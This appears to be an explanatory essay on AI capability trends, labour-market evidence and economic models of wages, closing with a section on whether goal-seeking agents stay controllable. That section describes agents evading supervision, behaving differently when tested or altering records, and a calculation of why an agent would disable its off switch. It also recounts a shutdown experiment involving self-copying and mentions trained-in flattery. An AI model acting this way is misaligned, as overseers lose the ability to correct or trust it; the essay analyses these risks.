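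*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the results depend on METR's methods. METR usually averages the times of only the successful human attempts, and counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, presumably because an error that changes all the task times by the same proportion doesn't affect the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the doubling time.

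Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the machines. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

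METR warns against concluding that a system with an 8-hour horizon could automate all jobs. It compares the system with a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project. Its tasks come from a few fields, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and can't be scored that way. The horizons are good evidence of fast progress within a fairly wide domain, but much weaker evidence of generality.

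The ARC Prize Foundation's test ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on generality, because it measures how well a system learns something unfamiliar. The system has to work out the rules of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the version in which every company's system runs inside the same supporting software. This improvement weakens any argument that machines cannot cope with new tasks. But the puzzles are small and have definite solutions, which most new jobs lack.

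In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on work closer to a job by giving them the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, though the findings in METR's November update are similar.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's latest tests of abilities that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI systems were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and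 its staff found none useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The way companies train these systems helps explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research topic, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

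Social skills are not necessarily safe from machines. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. A donation is easy to count, just as a program that runs is easy to check, which may explain why machines have done well at persuasion even though many people would have expected it to remain a human strength for longer than programming. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that machines are weakest where success is hard to measure, whether the work is technical or social.

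In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI to argue that the real tasks it completes are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, but METR spent 11 weeks studying the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. People still directed the research and used the models largely as assistants. Both findings could be true, since an assistant can speed up a team a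 great deal without being able to finish a long project alone. However, the estimate for Anthropic rests on benchmark scores, which Naam distrusts.

How much room people have to adapt depends on how long a task stays beyond machines' abilities. Suppose a machine can do 16-hour tasks and its horizon keeps doubling every four months. It would reach tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in a little over a year, which is less time than it takes to train a nurse or an electrician. If Naam is right, machines would take much longer to become capable of real work of that length, and slow adoption would give people further time. But someone choosing a career needs the work to last for decades, so a delay of ten years would not be much better for them than a delay of two.

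### Three kinds of work that could remain

Some work stays with people because machines cannot yet do it, some because customers prefer a person, and some because the law requires one. More capable machines threaten each kind of work in a different way.

Work that machines cannot yet do is the most exposed, because more capable machines could take it over. Much of the new work that AI has created may be of this kind. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) identifies 17 categories of occupation in which AI agents increase the demand for people, including the design of workflows that combine people and AI. It assumes that new jobs will replace 50 to 80 per cent of those lost. But that range is based on earlier waves of automation, when machines could not do the new tasks. A general machine might also learn to design the workflows.

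Checking what machines produce looks more durable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a shifting boundary between the work that AI agents carry out and the work that people verify. METR's results suggest why people might keep the job of verifying for some time, since someone has to decide whether a proposed test is useful, and the systems lacked that kind of judgement. But a machine with better judgement could do the checking too, and a person who understands the work less well than the machine would add little by reviewing it.

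People's preference for humans protects some work more firmly, as it did in chess, but Restrepo doubts that it protects as much as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and he asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". Parents surely wouldn't. The therapist case is less clear, because some patients want another person to understand them, and better advice from a machine doesn't give them that.

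Whether more capable machines can weaken a preference for human workers therefore depends on what the customer is paying for. If warmth and patience matter only as a means to getting well, a sufficiently good machine can make up for not being human. But a better machine is still no substitute when the customer wants a human being, as at a live performance. Restrepo expects that people may continue to provide hospitality and live performance, partly because replicating them would take so much computing power.

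Even then, customers who prefer work made by people, such as songs by human songwriters, need a way to tell which work that is, and this becomes harder as machines improve.

Legal protection does not depend on skill. However well a program judged cases, it could not send anyone to prison where the law reserved that decision for a judge. Such rules can outlast the practical reasons for them. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and still had the ban more than seventy years later, although drivers elsewhere had long filled their own tanks. But lawmakers can also relax the rules when a machine improves. From 1865, British law required someone to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on the road. Parliament dropped the rule for light vehicles in 1896, as practical cars were arriving.

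Greater capability thus puts pressure on these laws but does not repeal them. If a program made fewer errors than doctors, patients would suffer from a rule that only doctors may prescribe, and they could reasonably ask for its repeal. Countries that kept such rules might also lose business to countries that did not. A rule can also fail while still in force, if the official it names approves whatever the program recommends. A judge who did this would keep the post and the salary, but the program would in practice decide the cases.

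## Whether people could still earn a living beside machines better at everything

If the gaps in the tests of 2026 closed and machines did every task better than any person, including tasks that need judgement or charm, people would probably still find work. When employers assign a job, they consider what else the best worker could be doing, as well as who would do the job best. Some economists therefore disagree with the common expectation that human pay would fall to nothing, but this reasoning doesn't settle how much people would earn.

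### Why anyone would hire the worse doctor

Noah Smith, who writes an economics blog, accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every conceivable task. He still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people would have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. He made this argument in 2024 and republished it with clarifications as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026).

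He begins with a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The investor hires the secretary anyway, because he can't make deals while he is typing. Economists call the value of the best other use of someone's time, or of a piece of equipment, its opportunity cost. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if their opportunity cost is lower than another producer's, even if they do the task worse. The secretary gives up less by typing than the investor does, so the secretary has the comparative advantage in typing.

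Smith then puts an AI system in the investor's place. Suppose one unit of computing can run an AI doctor for an hour's appointment and produce $1,000 of value, five times the $200 a human doctor produces in the same hour. The same unit could produce $2,000 running an AI engineer, so using it for the appointment wastes $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient and the human does some other job worth, say, $50, they produce only $1,050, so it makes sense to hire the human doctor.

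The example works only if computing is scarce. Just as the investor has limited hours, the world has limited computing power at any moment, and human brains don't use it up. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint. If there were spare computing power, it could run the AI doctor while the rest ran the AI engineer, and a hospital would have much less reason to hire a person.

He also expects AI to make society very rich. If output per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would hardly hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. That may well be true of haircuts, if customers want a human barber. But rich people don't usually pay more for the worse of two products. If an AI appointment cost $50 and was better, a human doctor could charge $2,000 only to patients who wanted to see a human, the preference discussed in the last section.

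### Pay when computing gets cheaper

Smith's example specifies how much the human doctor produces, but not how much she earns. Her pay depends on the cost of replacing her. In an hour she does a fifth as much work as one unit of computing, so an employer could rent a fifth of a unit instead of hiring her.

If a unit of computing costs $2,000, the fifth of a unit needed to do an hour of her work costs $400. Her work is worth $200 an hour, so nobody would replace her, and she could earn up to that amount. If the price of a unit falls to $500, an employer can get the same work from a machine for $100 and will pay her no more than that. At $50 a unit, the most she can earn is $10 an hour, even though she is as good a doctor as before and medicine is still her comparative advantage. If her living expenses come to $15 for each hour she works, she can live on her pay only while a unit costs at least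 $75.

Readers have told Smith that he doesn't understand how cheap computing will become. He replies that no amount of abundance could make comparative advantage irrelevant. In his view, more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI for lesser tasks keeps rising "without limit".

He is right that demand can grow along with supply and hold the price up. But the price of computing depends on the least valuable job people still use it for, and he writes as if it depended on the most valuable one. Once engineers have enough computing for all the work worth $2,000 a unit, the next unit goes to something worth less. Similarly, people would pay almost anything for their first litre of water each day but almost nothing for the hundredth. So AI's opportunity cost rises or falls depending on whether people find valuable new uses for computing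 faster than companies build more of it.

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on AI, the economist Luis Garicano (2025) focuses on this race. He treats work as solving problems, each worth 1 when solved. Suppose that AI can solve 80 per cent of them. As long as there are more problems than computing power to tackle them, a unit of computing rents for 0.8, the average value it would produce without human help. Human time is valuable because it saves computing. People who know less than the AI work with its help, and people who know more take over the problems it can't solve.

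The outcome changes when there is more computing than the problems require, because some of it stands idle and its price falls to zero. If the AI can also work without human help, everyone who would have solved fewer than 80 per cent of the problems loses their job. A few experts stay on to handle the AI's failures, but fewer are needed as it improves. With computing free, the income goes to whoever owns the scarce opportunities for AI to do paid work.

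If every job still needs some human act, such as a physical examination or taking legal responsibility, plentiful computing has nearly the opposite effect. Human time becomes scarce, everyone has work, and workers receive all the income. Pay also becomes more equal, since deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a very capable free assistant.

Garicano's example is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 programs beat radiologists on some tests. Yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. Garicano attributes this to the variety of real cases and to liability, which keep a person in every job. But better programs could handle that variety, and lawmakers could change the liability rules.

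Businesses can also pay to create more opportunities. Someone has to turn a messy need into a task that an AI can attempt, supply the right data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. If this costs 0.3 per task and the AI's work is worth 0.8, firms keep creating tasks until computing is scarce again and a unit of it rents for 0.5. If it costs 0.8 or more, they stop, and the price of computing stays at zero. So Garicano thinks people would lose their work as horses did only if AI could work alone, computing outgrew the opportunities for using it, and new opportunities were expensive to create. He sees many unsolved problems in education, medicine, infrastructure and science.

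Garicano's result is a useful correction to the idea that a cheaper machine always leaves people without work. But it shows only that wages would stay above zero, which would be true even if the doctor earned $10 an hour. His model doesn't include the cost of living, so we can't use it to work out whether people would earn enough to live on.

### Competition for energy and land

In the repost, Smith restates his condition for people to have good jobs, which is that something has to limit the amount of AI without also limiting people. He names two such limits, a shortage of computing power and restrictions on how much energy and land data centres may use. He complains that most readers mistook his argument for a claim that good jobs were guaranteed.

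Energy is not a limit of this kind, because people need it too. If companies can make more computing simply by using more energy, the owners of AI might bid up energy prices until people could not afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. A doctor might then earn as many dollars as before but be unable to live on them. Smith sees milder versions of this in the past. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late nineteenth century, cash crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine that killed millions. He therefore regards the loss of land and energy as the real economic danger of AI, and favours laws that limit data centres.

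He hopes such laws will not be necessary, because many things besides energy limit the supply of chips. According to Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But what matters for wages is the price of computation, which fell for decades while factories became more expensive, because each generation of chips could do much more.

Steve Newman, who blogs about AI, raises another objection in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024). He points out that most work uses up something besides the worker's time, and a worse worker may damage these other inputs, such as a surgeon's patient or a driver's van. Nobody would want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, or a human delivery driver if machines drove more safely.

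The objection also applies when the human does no damage. Suppose the appointment in Smith's example requires a consulting room that costs $150 an hour. The human doctor then adds only $50, because $150 of her $200 goes to the room. A clinic with an AI doctor could pay $500 for a unit of computing and still offer up to $500 for the room. It would outbid her, and she would need to find work that used nothing an AI could use better.

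Newman adds that hiring people takes effort. An AI might finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person, let alone to find that person and agree on a price. People may also be unable to change jobs fast enough, a worry Smith shares. He thinks that if AI took over medicine for ten years and then left it to people again because computing had become more valuable elsewhere, the medical schools would have withered in the meantime.

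The two men then argued by email, and Newman published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He asked Smith to imagine a ruler of the planet who cares only about material wealth, and asked why that ruler would keep people alive to work as doctors when the same resources could go into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. A farm robot could clear land for a factory instead, and the electricity that lights people's homes could power the construction. It may be worth hiring a human doctor to free an AI for engineering, but it might be worth more to stop feeding the doctor and build another AI.

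Smith answered that this resembles a standard classroom example in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. Economists call even that outcome efficient, because nobody could gain without the owner losing something. He did not claim that markets would prevent it. He said it depends on the technology whether building more computers would be the best investment in the long run. A government could keep AI from crowding people out with a single rule limiting the energy that goes to data centres. Or it could nationalise natural resources and pay the proceeds to everyone, as Alaska does with some of its oil money.

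Smith and Newman ended up agreeing that people would have plenty of work if nature or governments limited the supply of AI. Without such a limit, people could live on shared wealth, but if wealth was not shared either, a large part of humanity might become destitute. Smith insisted only that this could not happen while AI still lacked some skills, and Newman added that he did not expect any serious natural limit.

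By this stage the argument relied very little on comparative advantage. Newman had already noticed in his blog post that it had shifted from the claim that economics guarantees people work to the claim that societies would not let people starve. The second claim may be true, but it is a prediction about politics.

### Barnett's model of wages

Matthew Barnett, who distrusts analogies between AI and anything else, put the question into an equation. He did so in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for a research group that studies trends in AI. By AGI he means much the same as Restrepo, machines that can replace people in every task. He starts from a formula that economists often use for the output of an economy:

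Y = A L^a K^b

Y is total output, L is the amount of labour, and K is the amount of capital, such as factories and roads. A stands for productivity, the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive numbers that determine how much output grows when labour or capital does. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output. The wage is therefore the rate at which Y rises with L:

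wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b

Since a is less than 1, the exponent a − 1 is negative, so adding labour lowers wages unless something else changes. If AGI can do everything a worker can, each AI system counts as one more worker.

Suppose that a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and that AI multiplies the labour force by ten while capital, such as factories and roads, stays the same. The wage is multiplied by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, so it falls by about 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage is also multiplied by 10^0.4, which cancels the fall.

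Barnett then adds land, which stands for anything essential that investment cannot increase. If land accounts for a fifth of output, a might be 0.5 and b might be 0.3. Increasing both labour and capital tenfold now multiplies the wage by 10^(−0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63.

| What grows tenfold | a | b | Change in wages | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 0.6 | 0.4 | −60% | 4.0 |
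| Labour and capital | 0.6 | 0.4 | none | 10 |
| Labour and capital, with land fixed | 0.5 | 0.3 | −37% | 6.3 |

Better technology could make up for the loss in the last row, but productivity would have to rise by 58 per cent for each tenfold increase in labour and capital. If the tenfold increase took thirty years, productivity would have to grow by about 1.5 per cent a year, roughly the rate industrial economies have often achieved. If it took ten years, productivity would have to grow by 4.7 per cent a year.

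Barnett thinks labour could easily outgrow capital at first, since the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But AI could also speed up construction and research, so he finds it plausible that wages would hold up or even rise for many years. He expects them to fall later, because technological progress cannot continue forever. Growth of only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

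That calculation proves that growth must stop eventually, but it doesn't make a stop within a century likely. A hundred years of growth at 1 per cent multiplies productivity by only 2.7, and Barnett himself believes we are still far from the limits. His pessimism about the coming century therefore depends much more on how fast AI multiplies than on the laws of physics.

Wages could in principle fall below what people need to live on. In an economy of people alone, this could not last, because workers would starve, labour would become scarce and pay would recover. But if AI can replace people completely, pay can fall to the cost of keeping a machine running and stay there, and that cost may be less than a person needs to live on. As Barnett points out, this is compatible with comparative advantage.

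He puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These numbers are his guess and do not come from the model. They reflect forces it leaves out, such as laws that protect workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust machines with management and government.

The predicted collapse in wages depends on counting AI as labour. If economists instead counted it as capital, as they do looms and lorries, ten times as much capital with the same amount of labour would multiply wages by 10^0.4, a rise of about 150 per cent. Capital raises wages in the formula because machines need people to work with them. Barnett's choice to count AI as labour is therefore right only if AI can do all the essential work without people.

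Smith describes a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which human labour complements machines until machines take over the last task. Human labour then becomes a poor substitute for machines, and wages drop suddenly, though not to zero. If their model is right, good wages in an economy that is 95 per cent automated would be little evidence of what wages will be after the last 5 per cent is automated.

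### What has happened to jobs so far

No employer can yet buy a machine that does everything better than people, so current figures are not a direct test of these models. They can show whether people have already begun to lose their livelihoods to less capable machines, and economists disagreed about this in 2026.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

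Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of these young workers lost their jobs. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

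The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed many more than before. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where they mostly use it to assist workers, employment was flat or rising.

Base pay hardly changed, which does not fit the models well. Barnett's formula assumes that wages fall until everyone who wants work has it. If pay stays the same and employers stop hiring instead, newcomers can lose the chance to earn a living long before wages approach subsistence.

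Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they take education into account, and some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which contains too many large firms.

*Will AI Replace Juniors* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the economists Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates. The two teams' results are compatible because they measured different things. Employment in exposed occupations can fall without unemployment rising, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a restaurant is not unemployed, and neither is one who stays at university. Neither result shows what the young people who missed those jobs now earn, which is the important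 question for livelihood.

Economists also disagree about the cause. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who thinks that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared and that remote work is the more likely reason. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates for remote jobs. People can often do AI-exposed jobs from home, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains when they account for remote work, but Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens when they account for remote work as well.

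The US Census Bureau has evidence against Deming on timing. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) compared younger and older workers in the same industries and found that hiring of younger workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released. Changes in interest rates may account for up to a quarter of younger workers' relative loss of employment, but they do not seem to explain the sudden drop in hiring. However, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the job market is weak for young people in general, but taken together the studies make it fairly likely that it has reduced hiring in a few occupations.

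Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a long-term need for more staff. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the work involved standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, while the others read that it involved tasks requiring judgement. On a scale from 1 to 5, the second group was 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. This supports the view that the kind of task matters more than the age of the worker.

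On average, however, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, and more so for beginners than for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced people would rise because firms would need them to supervise AI, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them. These are opinions about the future, and the survey did not collect figures on how many people each firm would hire. Still, they suggest that supervising AI may not create enough jobs to replace the lost ones. If firms stop training beginners, they may also run short of people who know enough to supervise AI.

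### Living on something other than wages

The models that predict low wages also predict enormous output, so people could live well on a share of it even if their work paid almost nothing.

In the first row of the table, if output was 100 before AI, workers received 60 and the owners of capital 40. Ten times as much labour raises output to 398. Labour's share is still 60 per cent, but people are now a tenth of the labour force, so they receive 24. The remaining 374 goes to the owners of the AI systems and of other capital. A tax of just under 10 per cent on that income would replace the 36 that workers lost. This calculation leaves out what the AI cost to build and how owners might react to the tax, but even a much higher rate would leave the owners far richer than before.

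When the amount of land is fixed, the proposal to share out income from natural resources looks even better. In the table's last row, human wages fall from 50 to about 32, while income from land rises from 20 to 126. If the public owned the land, or taxed its rent heavily, it could replace the lost wages several times over without touching the income of AI companies. Smith told Newman that sharing out resource income would be easier than making AI common property and would have the same result in the long run.

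Garicano's chapter gives a reason to be careful about what to tax. If computing becomes so plentiful that its price falls to zero, a government that relies on taxing data centres will collect very little. The money will go to whoever holds what is still scarce, which might be land, energy, a licence, a brand or access to customers. Investors in AI companies could make the same mistake, since a technology can transform an economy without making its suppliers rich.

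Most people own too little capital to live on, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out, but even a small holding could become valuable if output grew as much as in these examples. Since most people save from their wages, they would need to buy their shares before wages fell.

A government's taxes and payments also stop at its borders. If most AI companies and data centres are in a few rich countries, those governments can tax the income and share it among their own citizens. A worker in Kenya or Bangladesh could lose her wages to the same machines and have no claim on that money. A country with scarce land or minerals could tax those, but countries without them would depend on foreign aid.

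Barnett is pessimistic about wages but broadly optimistic about how people would live, because he expects investments, welfare payments and charity to support them. He thinks welfare and charity are especially promising if AI systems keep supporting human well-being. But he does not rule out that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and with wages below subsistence, they could not fall back on work. Whether people could defend such an income when nobody needs them as workers depends on political power. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and collect its profits, though he worries that AI systems might one day successfully demand to own themselves.

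## Whether machines that pursue goals can be compared with tools

Proposals for sharing out the income from AI assume that people own the machines and that the machines do what their owners want. Nobody had to worry that a loom or a lorry would pursue goals of its own. The driver, not the car, chooses the destination and finds another route when a road is closed. According to the agency objection, this is much of the reason earlier machines stayed under control, so their history is poor evidence about systems that choose how to reach a goal and try to get around obstacles.

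The objection would hold even for a narrow machine, because a system good only at computer security might still escape its operators' control.

### From the car to the AI agent

An ordinary car is at the bottom of the scale from tool to agent. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car does nothing to reach any destination.

A thermostat has a target temperature that someone sets, such as 20 degrees. It measures the room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to reach the target without supervision, but it can do nothing else. If someone leaves a window open, the heating may run all night, because the thermostat has no model of the room that includes the window.

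A chess engine compares possible actions by their consequences, so it finds moves that its programmers never thought of. It also pursues intermediate goals that nobody specified. DeepMind rewarded AlphaZero only for the results of its games, yet the program learned to keep its king safe and its pieces mobile because both help to win almost any game. But the engine can choose only among legal moves, and no legal move prevents a person from unplugging it.

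Today's AI agents are mostly language models that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a step, such as writing a program, searching the web or sending someone a message. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then outputs the next step. Nobody can list everything an agent might do with a computer and an internet connection, whereas the rules of chess define every possible move. The agent may also be able to reach the program that scores its work, the logs that record what it did and the people who supervise it. This is the biggest change on the scale for control, because the machine can now work around its supervision.

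The scale continues past anything that exists. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the risks of AI, gives an imaginary example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) A thermostat learns to control the windows, then upgrades the house, pays for research and finally builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace thinks people may not be very far along this scale, though far enough to be alarming.

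### Why an agent might have no wish to rule

LeCun expects AI to surpass people in every domain but still expects people to stay in charge. In a social media post summarised in The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he complains that the whole debate confuses intelligence with dominance. The cleverest people do not generally run companies or countries. He traces the wish to dominate to life in hierarchical groups, and argues that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have this wish, while orangutans, which are very intelligent but not social, do not. Politicians employ staff who are cleverer than they are, most of whom have no desire to replace them. "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member," he writes.

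The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he blames the fear on a muddled idea of intelligence that comes more from Nietzsche's will to power than from modern science.

They are right that ability and ambition are different, but LeCun's comparison with staff is weaker. An adviser who tried to seize power would have to get past colleagues about as clever as he is, and would risk prison. Also, nobody designed the adviser's temperament, whereas LeCun's sentence begins with "We will design". He is making a promise about engineering, and his opponents doubt that engineers can keep it.

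The design he has in mind also differs from the agents that companies now sell. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, and thinks human-level AI will probably need something other than today's language models. Even if such systems would be safe, we could conclude little from that about the safety of agents built on language models.

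LeCun's evolutionary argument applies to both kinds of system. It closely resembles Human Progress' reply to the gorilla problem, but *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, treats the survival instinct as the source of the impulse to dominate. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* concentrates on that instinct. HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. The article argues that the film gives a machine an animal's fear, since the goals of living things ultimately come from the spread of their genes, and a machine has no genes to spread.

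But the same essay mentions exceptions that support the opposing view. A honeybee stings and dies, and a male praying mantis may let the female eat him after mating. Staying alive helps with nearly every way of leaving offspring, so natural selection made it a nearly universal aim, except in the few cases where dying worked better. Even in animals, then, survival is a means to reproduction. A machine pursuing any goal that requires it to stay switched on might also try to preserve itself, without any evolutionary history.

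The comparison with dog breeding does not fully remove this worry. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, the philosopher Boudry also makes that comparison, and mentions that people have selected ChatGPT even for obsequiousness. This is a warning about such selection, because few users would say they wanted a flatterer. Companies trained their models on what people rewarded, which included flattery.

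### Turbojets and repeated correction

LeCun doesn't claim that the first capable agents will be safe. When OpenAI set out in 2023 to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence within four years, he objected that nobody ever "solved" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets. Engineers made them reliable by refining them repeatedly. When jet engines failed, investigators worked out why and manufacturers changed the design.

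Improving machines by repeated correction resembles the history of car safety, and both depend on people surviving each failure and learning from it. The comparison also assumes that a machine does not respond to being inspected. A cracked engine blade has the same crack on the test bench as in the air, but an agent can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or change the record of what it did. Engineers could still improve such a system by repeated correction, but they would first need to make sure they were seeing its real faults.

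Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, has argued that adopting the best practices of other engineering fields would be enough. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* replies that those practices start from a precise specification of what the system should do, and that hardly anyone working on AGI alignment proposes to write one. One reader pointed out that AI companies do write very long specifications of how a chatbot should behave, for instance when someone asks for medical advice or help making a bioweapon. Those documents cover situations their writers anticipated, but an agent is useful largely because it can find steps that nobody has thought of.

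### Instrumental goals

The best-known reply to LeCun predates his argument. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Both described instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with many other goals.

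The argument has four steps.

1. A system has a goal and chooses whichever action best serves it.
2. For most goals, it helps to keep running, to have more money, energy or computing power, and to stop anyone from changing the goal.
3. A capable enough system will discover this and act on it.
4. People want those resources too, and they want to be able to switch the system off or change it, so the system comes into conflict with them.

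None of these steps requires a wish to dominate. Bostrom shared LeCun's premise, since he held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Grace illustrates the conflict with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible in principle, because everything could be a red cube. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, they will compete for energy.

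A little arithmetic shows how resistance to being switched off could arise in the same way. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 for failing. It would finish 90 per cent of the time if nobody interfered, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If the agent could disable its off switch without a penalty, its expected score would rise from 0.81 to 0.9. An agent that chooses the action with the higher expected score would therefore disable the switch, even if it had no aversion to being off. A penalty of more than 0.09 for tampering would reverse the decision, but only if the designers had foreseen that kind of tampering and training had produced a system that took the penalty into account.

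Hinton accepts a version of this argument. He once told an audience about a chatbot that learned it faced a shutdown, and he concluded, "They want to survive like we do." According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email explaining that the company had lost interest in renewable energy and was therefore shutting the chatbot down, and describing how it might copy itself to another server. When asked whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will see that it needs to survive.

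His answer is the instrumental argument, which does not require an instinct. The test supports it only weakly, because the researchers used their instruction and email to supply the extreme goal in the argument's first step and point out the means in its second. A system that then tries to save itself can follow the reasoning, but this doesn't show how often a system with an ordinary task would reason this way without prompting.

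### How goal-directed a useful system has to be

Grace agrees that the argument works for one kind of system, which economists call a utility maximiser. It ranks every possible outcome on a single scale and always does whatever it expects to score highest. No such system can exist, because the calculation is too large for any computer. She therefore calls all real goal-seeking systems, including people, pseudo-agents. She asks how close to a maximiser a system must be before it becomes dangerous, and whether anyone would want to build one that close.

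Her simplest example is a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably. It would never disable its own off switch, because no rule leads to that action, and it would have no tendency to become more single-minded. Such a robot does not fit the first step of the argument, but it is still useful.

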